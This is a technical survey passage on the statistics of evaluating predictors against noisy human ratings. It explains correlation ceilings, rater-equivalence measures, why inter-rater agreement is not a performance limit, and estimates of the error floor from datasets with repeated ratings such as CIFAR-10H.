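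Another way to estimate the full panel's reliability is to split the raters into two halves and correlate the halves' averages. The full panel is twice as large as each half, so the evaluator corrects this correlation using Spearman–Brown with $k=2$. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) did this for 25 people who had judged how authentic AI-generated images looked. They repeatedly split the group into 12 and 13, corrected the average correlation and then took the square root to get the ceiling. The square root is easy to forget because the corrected figure is already a correlation between human ratings and looks like a ceiling.

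### Three numbers called the human ceiling

If two panels come from the same population and share no raters, their averages correlate at $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of panels of size $a$ and $b$. A perfect predictor behaves like a panel of unlimited size, whose reliability is 1. The table applies this formula to the example with a single-rater reliability of 0.25.

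| Comparison | Formula | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater against a separate panel of $k$ | $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_k}$ | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| One panel of $k$ against another | $\rho_k$ | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Perfect predictor against a panel of $k$ | $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Only the bottom row gives an upper limit for a predictor. The top row is the right benchmark for replacing one rater, and the middle row shows what to expect if the evaluator repeats the study with new raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the human figure belongs in the middle row at $k=1$, while the limit on the judge's score is in the bottom row at $k=3$.

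The top row applies only when the panel excludes the rater. If the rater's own score is part of the average, the expected correlation rises to $\sqrt{\rho_1/\rho_k}$. In a panel of five, one rater would correlate at 0.63 with the average of all five but only 0.38 with the average of the other four.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) separates these quantities for essay marking, where researchers have often treated agreement between two human markers as the ceiling. One of its datasets, ELLIPSE, contains essays by English learners, each marked by two people from a pool of 26. Averaged over six traits such as grammar and cohesion, agreement between the two markers is 0.50, the benchmark for a single marker is 0.58 and the ceiling is 0.82. A scorer built on BERT, a small language model, reached 0.54, which is above the agreement between markers but well below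 the ceiling.

Uto also tested the formula on simulated essays with known true scores from 0 to 10. When each of two markers had errors with a standard deviation of three points, the agreement between the true scores and the markers' average was 0.797, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.806. The agreement between the two markers was only 0.48.

Uto's agreement measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is close to a correlation but also penalises differences in average and spread. His ceiling therefore assumes a predictor rescaled to match the spread of the panel's averages. Exact expected ratings vary less than panel averages because they contain no noise. Under Uto's approximation, a predictor that outputs them without rescaling scores $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ instead of $\sqrt{\rho}$. For single raters with a reliability of 0.25, this score is 0.40. Doubling every prediction's distance from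 the mean raises it to 0.50 but makes the predictions less accurate.

Other papers from 2026 use the word "ceiling" less consistently. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked people how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person with phrases such as "a chiseled jawline". They call both each rater's average correlation with the other raters' mean and the square root of ICC(1,k) ceilings. One sentence in their appendix gives ICC(1,k) itself as the upper bound, but their formula correctly takes the square root. They add that sampling noise may let a model exceed either number. However, a model can exceed the first even without sampling noise if it is less noisy than a typical rater.

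Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, collected ratings from 921 people on how strongly properties apply to words, with and without a surrounding sentence. Depending on the condition, single-rater reliability ($\rho_1$) was 0.24 to 0.40 and the reliability of eight-rater averages was 0.72 to 0.84, which gives ceilings of 0.85 to 0.92. They divide their system's correlations by these ceilings and obtain 0.75 to 0.81. On this scale a perfect predictor would score 1, which they describe as human-level agreement. A single participant would be expected to score $\sqrt{\rho_1}$, or 0.49 to 0.63, so by this measure the system does better than a typical participant.

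*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares the properties that people and language models list for abstract words. It defines the ceiling as the correlation between two full panels and describes this as the most a noiseless model could reach. In one experiment that correlation is 0.909, so a perfect predictor could reach 0.95. The difference doesn't affect the paper's main finding, because the best models reach only about 0.33. Likewise, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* reports a correlation of 0.262 with local people's ratings and a ceiling of 0.737, so rater disagreement cannot explain most of the shortfall.

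The definition matters more in a second task from *The Grounding Gap*, where people and models rated words on 14 dimensions such as emotion and visual form. The best model had an average correlation of 0.76. The appendix gives an average panel-to-panel correlation of 0.78, and the model would look almost perfect if that were the ceiling. The square root of 0.78 is 0.88, which is close to the ceiling of 0.89 in the main text and leaves the model room to improve.

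Re Depaolini and Hasson also calculate a lower ceiling that allows for noise in the predictor. They trained each image model ten times from different random starting points, measured how well the ten sets of predictions correlated, and used that correlation in place of one panel's reliability in $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$. This ceiling applies only to a single model with that much variation between training runs, and averaging the ten versions' predictions could raise it.

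### Eighty raters and a speaking test

The gap between a single rater and the ceiling is widest when the panel is large. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) analysed an archive of 140 English speeches, nearly all by Asian learners. The speeches are 90-second extracts from role-plays about part-time jobs. About 80 trained raters scored them from 0 to 10 on each of ten criteria.

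For fluency, the average of the 80 raters has a reliability of 0.979, so the ceiling is 0.99. A single rater's reliability is 0.371, and pairs of raters correlated at 0.39. The formula $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_k}$ predicts a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the consensus, and the measured mean was 0.62. For the other criteria, the mean correlation between a single rater and the consensus was 0.57 to 0.62, and the ceiling was about 0.99.

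Uehara measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which leaves out constant differences in strictness between raters. This suits a study in which every rater scores every speech, because a strict rater then lowers all the averages equally and the correlation doesn't change. If different speeches went to different raters, strictness would add noise to the comparison, and ICC(1,k) would count that noise as error.

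The median rater correlated with the consensus at 0.73, well above the mean of 0.62, so a minority of raters must have agreed with it much less than the rest. The formula treats all raters as equally noisy, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Someone deciding whether a program could replace a typical trained rater should therefore also compare the program's correlation with the median.

The program Uehara evaluated combines measurements of speech timing, such as the share of time spent in silence, with a language model's judgement of fluency. On the 130 learner speeches with usable audio, its scores had a correlation of 0.818 with the consensus. That was higher than the correlation for 81% of the raters, the best of whom reached 0.88. Uehara's company runs the program, but he did not fit it to the human ratings. The "single-human ceiling" in his title is a benchmark for replacing a person,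 and both the program and many of the raters exceed it.

Dividing 0.818 by 0.99 gives an estimated correlation of 0.83 between the program's scores and the expected fluency rating. This is approximate because Uehara correlated ranks and the formula is for Pearson's correlation. With so many raters, panel noise accounts for very little of the program's shortfall from a perfect correlation.

### Unequal noise and ρ-Perfect

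Raters agree about some items more than others, and items may also have different numbers of ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the ceiling by calculating the noise for each item separately:

$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{S^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2/k_i}{S^2}}.$$

Here $S^2$ is the variance of the items' average ratings, $s_i^2$ is the variance of the individual ratings of item $i$, $k_i$ is the number of those ratings, and $n$ is the number of items. The sum estimates the average noise in the panel averages. Subtracting it from $S^2$ leaves an estimate of $V$, the variance of the expected ratings. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

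When every item has the same number of ratings, the square of ρ-Perfect is exactly ICC(1,k), even if raters disagree much more about some items than others. ρ-Perfect therefore has an advantage only when the number of ratings varies between items. Suppose half the items have two ratings and half have 18, all with a single-rater reliability of 0.25. Treating every item as having ten ratings, the average, gives a ceiling of 0.88. The actual ceiling is 0.74 because the items with two ratings are so noisy.

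Two similar panels should correlate at the square of ρ-Perfect, and Cumlin used this to validate the estimate. He knew of no public dataset rated by two separate panels, so he split existing datasets in half, dividing either the raters or each item's ratings. He then calculated ρ-Perfect from only one half and compared its square with the correlation between the halves.

Cumlin did this for two sets of speech recordings, a set of film ratings and a set of 60 songs. For BVCC, a speech dataset with eight ratings per clip, splitting the raters gave a prediction of 0.798 and an actual correlation of 0.801. For the films, the figures were 0.734 and 0.728. The largest error was on SOMOS, the other speech dataset, where the prediction was 0.258 and the correlation 0.297. When he split each clip's ratings instead of the raters, the prediction and the correlation were both 0.281.

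Cumlin also compared the method with another intraclass correlation, ICC(2,k), which assumes that every item has the same number of ratings. On the film data, ICC(2,k) was 0.898, although the two halves correlated at only 0.728. He thinks the likely cause of the gap is the uneven number of ratings, since films in the full dataset have between five and 583 each.

These tests support ρ-Perfect as an estimate of how well a similar panel would reproduce the averages. They are weaker evidence that raters err independently. Cumlin reports that the covariance between the two halves, given the item, is below $10^{-18}$ in every dataset. An estimate from real ratings would vary by far more than that by chance, so the figure probably comes from how he calculated it.

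Cumlin then applied the method to DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of speech recordings. On 2,500 clips with five ratings each, its correlation was 0.873 against a ceiling of 0.954. On clean recordings it was 0.621 against 0.816, and on recordings with bursts of distortion it was 0.392 against 0.701. The lower ceilings explain part of the drop, but the gap between the program's correlation and the ceiling also widens.

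Reliability falls when items are more alike, so a lower ceiling doesn't necessarily mean that raters have become more erratic. In the earlier example, where half the answers had 75% approval and half had 25%, the ceiling with five raters was 0.79. If the approval rates were 60% and 40%, the ceiling would be 0.42, while the floor under squared error would rise only from 0.0375 to 0.048. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a correlation ceiling calculated for one set of items to a subset of those items or to another benchmark.

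### What the ceiling assumes

The formulas assume that raters' errors on an item are independent. This assumption fails when the members of one panel share an error that the rest of the population doesn't make, perhaps because they discussed the answers first. Uto warns that the actual ceiling may then be lower than the estimate, since averaging doesn't remove shared errors. An error that the whole population makes doesn't violate the assumption, because it is part of the expected human annotation.

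Mistakes that raters share can make the estimated ceiling much too high. Suppose the true single-rater reliability is 0.25, but a tenth of the error variance comes from mistakes that the whole panel shares on each item. These mistakes increase the agreement between raters, so an evaluator with 20 raters would estimate a ceiling of 0.95. A predictor that output the population's expected ratings would actually correlate with the panel's average at 0.83. Even an unlimited number of raters with the same shared mistakes would raise that only to 0.88. Splitting the panel in half doesn't reveal the problem because both halves make those mistakes.

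The formulas also assume that each item gets a fresh draw of raters. If the same few people rate everything, a predictor can learn their particular tastes, so its correlation can exceed $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ and its squared error can fall below $\sigma^2/k$.

The rater population must stay the same too. If a predictor outputs population A's expected ratings, its correlation with the average rating of a panel from population B is $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ times the correlation between the two populations' expected ratings. If that correlation is 0.8 and the panel's ceiling is 0.93, the predictor reaches about 0.75. The ceiling is still 0.93 for a predictor that outputs population B's expected ratings.

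The ceiling is an expected value, and both it and the predictor's score are estimated from a limited number of items. With 50 items and a true correlation of 0.79, the observed correlation falls between about 0.66 and 0.88 in 95% of samples, by the usual approximation. A predictor that scores 0.85 against an estimated ceiling of 0.79 may therefore have exceeded it by chance.

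## Simulations and system comparisons: agreement between raters as a supposed limit

Evaluators often skip these calculations and treat the agreement between two raters as the ceiling. They reason that if two people give the same verdict on 58% of answers, no predictor can match a person's verdict more often than that.

One line of algebra refutes this. Suppose each rater independently says "helpful" with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both say yes or both say no, while a predictor that always gives the likelier answer matches each of them with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger:

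$$p^2+(1-p)^2 \le \max(p,\,1-p).$$

For the plant answer, with $p=0.7$, the raters agree 58% of the time and the predictor matches each of them 70% of the time. The agreement rate is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the predictor's match rate. The two rates are equal only when the population is unanimous or evenly split. The gap is widest at $p=0.75$, where it is 12.5 percentage points. The predictor's match rate is the actual ceiling for matching a single rater, and it equals one minus the classification floor derived earlier.

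A predictor can exceed the agreement between raters by even more when the raters are two particular people with fixed opinions. Suppose the two give the same verdict on 80% of items. A predictor that matches them on those items and sides with either one on the rest will agree with them 90% of the time, averaged across the two.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim that agreement between raters limits how well a system can perform. They quote six papers that assert it, none of which cites a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. Some of the quotations make a weaker claim than the one that spread. Resnik and Lin, for instance, wrote that agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance", which is a limit on measurement rather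 than on the system's performance.

The search service also looked for counterexamples in about 100 papers that mentioned both rater agreement and a system's score. It found six papers that reported a total of 20 systems scoring above the agreement between raters. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836. Because the search kept only systems that exceeded agreement, these figures don't show how often that happens.

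Some of the comparisons are also uneven. Most set a system's F1 score beside the raters' agreement, often reported as Cohen's kappa. F1 combines the share of a system's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two measures coincide only when chance agreement is close to zero. One of the six papers concerns detecting deception in real trials, where whether a witness lied is an external target, so rater agreement need not limit a system. A competition to extract timelines from clinical notes is a stronger case, because a few systems exceeded even the agreement between ordinary raters and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

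Boguslav and Cohen argue that noise doesn't explain why systems score above the agreement between raters, because agreement and system score correlate at 0.81 across the 20 systems. But easy tasks raise both numbers, so the two would correlate even if every system had exceeded agreement by luck.

### Simulated raters

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim that agreement between raters limits model performance, using artificial raters whose noise and biases they could set. They also describe the harm that accepting the claim can do. SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of word similarity, was created in 2015 partly because models had reached the level of rater agreement on older datasets. If agreement is not a ceiling, those datasets could still have been used to measure improvement.

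In the first experiment, each item is a number $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each of two raters says yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both raters label 100 test items. Each rater also labels half of the 1,000 training items, and a logistic regression learns from the combined labels. Over 100 repetitions, the regression's average F1 against the two raters was 0.67, while the raters' average F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappa values were about 0.35 and 0.16.

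The regression's kappa of 0.35 would normally look poor, but it was practically at the true ceiling. Averaging the two sides of the inequality over these items gives an expected kappa of 0.17 between raters and 0.35 for the best possible predictor.

Agreement between raters still correlated at 0.48 with the regression's score across the repetitions. Richie and colleagues suspect that people mistake agreement for a cap partly because of this correlation and partly because most past models performed too poorly to reach it. The two simulated raters follow the same rule, so they could also be one person rating everything twice, which means that a rater's consistency with themselves is not a ceiling either.

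The second experiment makes the raters less alike and the predictor less well informed. In a form equivalent to theirs, rater $j$ says yes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(x_1+m x_2+b_j)}}.$$

Here $b_j$ is the rater's leniency, which is positive for one rater and equally negative for the other. A larger $\gamma$ makes both raters more consistent. The feature $x_2$ is something the raters notice but is not available to the predictor, and $m$ is its importance relative to $x_1$. Richie and colleagues tried leniencies of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the same three values for $m$, and 1, 3 and 6 for $\gamma$. They ran each combination with a predictor that outputs the more likely answer and with one that samples its answers from its estimated probabilities. They simulated each of the 54 resulting settings 400 times.

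The predictor did better in 46 of them. Differences in the raters' leniency widened its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other. It also led in the setting that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, where the raters had a kappa of 0.61, differed slightly in leniency and responded a little to the hidden feature.

All eight losses occurred when the hidden feature mattered. The predictor that picks the more likely answer lost only once, when the raters were equally lenient and highly consistent, and the hidden feature was half as important as the visible one. If these raters were perfectly consistent, they would always agree with each other, but a predictor that uses only $x_1$ would match them on 85% of items.

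The other seven losses came from the predictor that answers at random. With $\gamma=1$ and no hidden feature, it is effectively a third rater with average leniency, so it has no advantage over two raters who are equally lenient. At higher values of $\gamma$, the procedure, as Richie and colleagues describe it, sharpens the predictor's probabilities a second time. The predictor is then less noisy than the raters, so these settings are an easier test than they appear.

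Because Richie and colleagues chose the values of $m$ so that both outcomes would occur, the count of 46 out of 54 isn't an estimate of how often real systems exceed rater agreement. Whether a reward model exceeds it depends on how much the model misses of what raters respond to, and on how noisy the ratings are.

### What exceeding agreement proves

A predictor can exceed the raw agreement between raters without reading the answers. Suppose 85% of people find each answer in half of a test set helpful, and 45% find each answer in the other half helpful. Two raters agree 62.5% of the time, but a program that calls every answer helpful agrees with a rater 65% of the time. The best possible predictor would reach 70%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 for the program and 0.18 for the raters.

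If the predictor does respond to the answers, exceeding the agreement between raters shows that it is less noisy than a typical rater. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, explains how this could make an imitator better than the people it learned from. When people give different answers to a question, the squared error of their average answer is never larger than the average of their squared errors. A program that learns to give the average answer therefore does at least as well as the typical person.

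Such an imitator removes the raters' noise but keeps their systematic error, so its squared error on the false overwatering diagnosis is still 0.49, compared with 0.70 on average for a single rater. If it must give a yes-or-no verdict, it does worse than a single rater, because it always gives the wrong answer that 70% of people would give ("correct"), while a random rater is right 30% of the time. Averaging improves yes-or-no verdicts only where most people are right.

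Cunningham distinguishes four standards for "superhuman" performance. A program's error could be smaller than people's average error, the error of their average answer, the error of the best individual, or the error of whoever is best on each question. Removing noise is enough to meet the first standard, but an imitator that reproduces the average answer only ties on the second.

Cunningham thinks imitators can easily meet the first three standards if they also combine different people's expertise. For example, a program could learn from radiologists who each label only the scans they specialise in, and outperform every one of them. If the radiologists also labelled scans outside their specialities, the program would learn a mixture of expert and inexpert answers and could do worse than the specialists. The fourth standard requires more, such as combining facts that no single person knows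 all of.

On some tasks, human judgement defines success. Cunningham's examples include the meaning of a sentence and content moderation, where a majority vote or a senior employee's considered judgement determines the correct answer. A program can be more consistent than individuals on such tasks, or beat amateurs when experts set the standard, but it can't be more correct than the judgement that defines correctness. Judging whether an answer is pleasant to read is another such task. The best a predictor can do on these tasks is reproduce the expected human annotation without error.

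Other tasks have factually correct answers, but their benchmarks still use human labels, so nobody would notice if a program became more accurate than people. For image recognition, Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of real dogs, or blurring existing photographs, so that the right answer doesn't depend on what a rater sees.

Cunningham also points to a summarising model that its developers trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. This result concerns the ceiling on the rated model, not on the predictor, since people can recognise a good summary without being able to write one. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters rewarded.

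### Bounds on accuracy when the truth is unknown

To claim that a classifier is more accurate than people, an evaluator has to estimate both accuracies against true labels that may be unavailable. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) derive an upper bound on the average rater's accuracy and a lower bound on the classifier's. If the classifier's lower bound exceeds the rater's upper bound, the classifier is more accurate than the average rater, provided that two assumptions hold.

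The upper bound assumes that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If each is right with probability $a$, both are right with probability at least $a^2$. Two raters who are both right must agree, so the agreement rate is at least $a^2$, and the average rater's accuracy is at most the square root of that rate. With agreement of 0.58, accuracy can't exceed about 0.76.

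For a finite group of raters, the proof averages over all pairs, including each rater paired with themselves. Xu and colleagues prefer a tighter version that leaves out the self-pairs, and use it to calculate their confidence scores. This version can fail when raters differ in ability. If one rater is always right and the other guesses between two options, they agree half the time, so the formula gives a limit of 0.71, but their average accuracy is 0.75. The problem should be small when the labels come from a large pool in random order.

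The lower bound on the classifier's accuracy is its agreement with a reference label, usually the raters' majority vote. This bound holds if, when the majority is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one. The agreement it gains by matching the majority's mistakes is then no greater than the accuracy it gains by answering those items correctly.

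A classifier trained on human labels may break this assumption by learning the mistakes people share. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which human labels are right on 90% of items. Agreement data alone can't distinguish a classifier that is always right from one that repeats every human mistake and makes an equal number of its own. Both score 90% against the human labels, although the second classifier's true accuracy is 80%.

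Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of 100 generated images. Ten crowd workers named the most common colour in each image of one set, and ten named the most common shape in each image of the other. Both assumptions held. When the workers' majority was wrong about the shape, the stronger of two classifiers was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But the classifiers were trained on other generated images, which the workers hadn't labelled, so the classifiers couldn't have learned the workers' mistakes. The test therefore doesn't cover the case in which the assumption is most doubtful.

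They then applied the bounds to published results. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which raters decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On its 10,000 test pairs, with five raters each, the tighter bound on the average rater's accuracy was 87.9%. A model called SemBERT agreed with the reference labels on 91.9% of pairs, which gave a confidence above 0.999 that it was more accurate than the average rater. For film reviews sorted into positive and negative, the best model scored 97.1% against a bound of 93.9%, but the confidence was only 0.62 because the test set was smaller. With five grades of sentiment, no model exceeded the bound. These confidence scores allow for chance in the choice of test items but not for the possibility that an assumption is false.

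### Differences that uncertain labels hide

Low agreement among experts can make a weak predictor look like an expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert as a biased coin that matches the majority label as often as other experts do. When experts split 60–40 between two options, the modeled expert scores about 60%, while random guessing scores 50%.

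With single-rater labels, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the share of people who give the more common verdict on an item and $q$ the probability that a predictor gives it. The predictor matches a random rater with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

A perfect predictor scores 95% at $p=0.95$ and 60% at $p=0.6$, while a coin-flipper scores 50% at both. An evaluator would need over 30 times as many items at $p=0.6$ to detect the difference between the two with the same confidence.

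Elangovan and colleagues show the pattern in 500 chest X-rays, using the majority label from five radiologists to compare three other radiologists with several AI models. The pattern is clearest for detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. On the 50 images where the five had split three to two, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.75 and the other radiologists averaged 0.72. On the 345 where the five were unanimous, Gemini 3 scored 0.76 and the other radiologists averaged 0.98. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 and the radiologists had almost equal scores overall (0.66 and 0.68), but scored 0.35 and 0.70 on the unanimous images. This gap is much less certain, because only about six of the unanimous images showed an enlarged heart.

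They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. They also use the coin model to answer Richie and colleagues, but this argument is wrong. They claim that when experts split 60–40, any classifier has an expected accuracy of 60%, and that a model could score above people in this range by chance. The coin describes someone who answers like a randomly drawn expert. A predictor that always gives the more common verdict does better. If the label is the majority vote of five raters from a 60–40 population, that predictor is right 68% of the time, while a sixth rater is right only 54% of the time. Chance also can't explain Richie and colleagues' result, since the predictor's lead was an average over 100 simulations, with a p-value below $10^{-25}$.

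### How many raters a predictor is worth

Whether contested items should count for less depends on how bad a mistake is. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a moderation system that misses a comment. Missing one that 90% of people would flag seems worse than missing one that 60% would flag, but scoring against the majority vote counts the two mistakes equally. Scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the results gives the first mistake more weight, because it lowers the expected score on that item from 0.9 to 0.1, while the second lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4.

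They recommend this method unless there is a fact to get right and every mistake does the same harm. In that case the evaluator should score against the facts. If the facts are unavailable, no panel size guarantees the right result, and a panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

To make a score easier to interpret, Resnick and colleagues propose *rater equivalence*, the size of the smallest human panel that outscores the predictor. The evaluator combines a benchmark panel's labels into one answer per item and scores it against other raters, the same way the predictor is scored. Repeating this for panels of different sizes gives a "power curve". In their illustration, a classifier scores just below a two-person panel, and they interpolate its rater equivalence as 1.96.

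For the plant answer, the majority vote of a benchmark panel matches a fresh rater 58% of the time with one member, 61% with three, 63% with five and 67% with eleven. The rate approaches a ceiling of 70% as the panel grows. Agreement between two raters is the one-member case, so it falls below the ceiling. A predictor that always gives the more common verdict matches a fresh rater more often than any finite panel does, though for the overwatering diagnosis that verdict is false.

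The result depends on how the evaluator combines the panel's votes. If people approve of most answers, a three-to-two vote against an answer may be due to chance in who was on the panel. A simple majority vote wastes information in that case. A poor rule lowers the panels' scores and makes the predictor look equivalent to more people than it is. Resnick and colleagues instead estimate the probability of the next rater's verdict from the votes so far and the pattern of votes across the dataset. They prove that this is the best way to combine anonymous votes when the score is cross-entropy.

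The same idea works with correlations. The fluency program that Uehara tested had an estimated correlation of 0.83 with the expected rating. With a single-rater reliability of 0.371, the average of three raters would correlate with the expected rating at 0.80 and the average of four at 0.84, so the program does almost as well as the average of four of those trained raters. If the raters were more reliable, the same correlation would match the average of fewer raters.

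## Datasets with repeated ratings: how well the error floor can be measured

The calculations so far assumed a known split of opinion, such as 70–30 on the plant answer. Real datasets contain only a sample of votes on each item, often three to five. An evaluator has to estimate the split from those votes, and errors in that estimate carry over to the estimate of the floor.

### Averaging the smaller share

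Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a direct estimate for yes-or-no labels. For each item, take the share of people who give the less common answer, then average over the $n$ items:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,\,1-c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the share of the population that says yes to item $i$. The method needs no model and not even the items themselves, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' recorded opinions without releasing patient data. With exact population shares, the estimate is right on average.

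Shares from small panels give an estimate of the error floor that is too low. If three raters judge the plant answer, 37% of panels are unanimous and contribute zero, while the rest split two to one and contribute a third. The average is 0.21, below the true floor of 0.30. Five raters give 0.25 and ten give 0.29. A single rater always gives zero. Adding more items doesn't help, because the bias is in the same direction for all of them.

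Ishida and colleagues offer a remedy for evaluators who know from another source which answer most of the population would give. These evaluators can count the votes that disagree with that answer, even when those votes are the majority of a panel. This removes the bias, even with one vote per item. But learning the population's majority answer for each item normally takes many raters, which the evaluators who need the remedy don't have.

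In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama work out how fast the bias shrinks. It never pushes the estimate up on average. For an item with a yes-share of $q$ and $m$ raters, its size is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{m\,|2q-1|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}.$$

The first expression applies to an item that 95% of people approve, and 50 raters reduce the bias to about 0.001 or less. Only the second applies to an evenly split item, where the estimate from 50 raters still averages 0.44 instead of 0.50. The estimate is therefore most biased on contested items, which contribute most to the floor.

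### CIFAR-10H and a floor for the wrong labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. A later dataset, CIFAR-10H, adds about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, estimated the error floor for each grouping from the human labels, and compared it with the errors of four image classifiers. The best classifier, a Vision Transformer, misclassified 0.05% of images when separating animals from artefacts. Its error was below the estimated floor for all four groupings.

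No predictor can have an error below the true floor except by luck, so the researchers first suspected that the model had in effect been trained on some of the test images. CIFAR-10's test set contains near-copies of some training images. The researchers tested the model on a version of the test set with those near-copies replaced, and on a set of entirely new photographs. Its error rose, especially on the new photographs, but stayed below the floor.

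The explanation lay in how the images were labelled. CIFAR-10's creators searched the web for words such as "cat", shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and asked people to remove any that didn't belong. The CIFAR-10H raters saw only the shrunken picture and had to choose among ten classes, which is much harder. Their disagreement sets a floor on the error in predicting how a person will label the shrunken picture, but the Vision Transformer was predicting the original labels.

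When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn at random from CIFAR-10H, its error was at or slightly above the floor. If 80% of those raters call a picture an animal, even a model that always gives the original label is wrong on that picture 20% of the time. The researchers also collected several labels per image for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The estimated floor was 3.48%, and a classifier's error against the same kind of label was 3.85%. This comparison is sound, but the real gap may be smaller because of the few-rater bias.

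An evaluator of reward models could easily repeat the CIFAR-10H mistake. For instance, they might estimate a floor from crowd workers who read one answer in isolation, then compare it with a model's error in predicting users' ratings of their own conversations.

Ushio and colleagues make a related slip when they illustrate their bound. They calculate that the bias for CIFAR-10H is at most 0.0028, compared with 0.557 under the older bound of Ishida and colleagues. The calculation needs an upper limit on the floor, and they use the Vision Transformer's error of 0.0005, which was measured on the original labels rather than the CIFAR-10H labels. If the floor for CIFAR-10H labels were as high as 1%, their formula would give a bound of 0.014.

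Ushio and colleagues do have a method for cases where the vote shares come from the wrong labelling process, provided that the evaluator also has one label per item from the right one. They show that it isn't enough to calibrate the shares, which means adjusting them so that, for example, 80% of the items with a share of 80% have the label "yes". Suppose half the items are certainly "yes" and half certainly "no", so the floor is zero. A method that assigns 0.5 to every item is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a floor of 0.5, which would be right for a predictor that couldn't tell the items apart.

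Their solution, isotonic calibration, sorts the items by their original shares and finds the sequence of new shares that best fits the single labels and never decreases. Averaging the smaller of each new share and its complement then gives an estimate that approaches the true floor as the number of items grows, if the original shares put the items in the right order. For CIFAR-10, the images people are unsure about as thumbnails must also be the ones with doubtful original labels. A photograph that was clear at full size but blurred when shrunk would break this assumption. The method brought the estimate for CIFAR-10 much closer to the Vision Transformer's error.

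Nobody knows the true floor of a real dataset, so Ushio and colleagues tested the methods by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimates rose by the right amount. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of the six datasets. One dataset contains accept-or-reject decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Ishida and colleagues had earlier used the reviewers' average scores to estimate a floor of 6.8% to 9.6% for these decisions, depending on the year. This floor applies to predictions based only on the average score, so a predictor that also used the text of the reviews might do better.

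### Fano's bound and the entropy of a few votes

Another way to estimate a floor starts from the entropy of the votes. Suppose there are $K$ possible labels, the votes on an item have entropy $H$ in bits, and a predictor is wrong about a random vote with probability $e$. Fano's inequality states that

$$h(e) + e\log_2(K-1) \ge H,$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$. Imagine someone who knows the predictor's guess and wants to know the vote. They need to learn whether the guess was wrong, which takes $h(e)$ bits on average, and if it was, which of the other $K-1$ labels is right, which takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Together these must cover the entropy. The smallest $e$ that satisfies the inequality is a lower limit on the error.

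With two labels, Fano's bound equals the true error floor, so the plant answer's 0.88 bits give a floor of 0.30. With more labels the bound can be far too low, because it allows for the remaining votes being spread evenly over all the other labels. If people split 60–40 between two of seven emotions, the true floor is 0.40 but Fano's bound is 0.145. The bound can also be too low if entropy is averaged across items first. If half the items in a yes-or-no test are unanimous and half are evenly split, the average entropy is 0.5 bits, which gives a bound of 0.11. Applying the bound to each item and then averaging gives 0.25, the correct floor.

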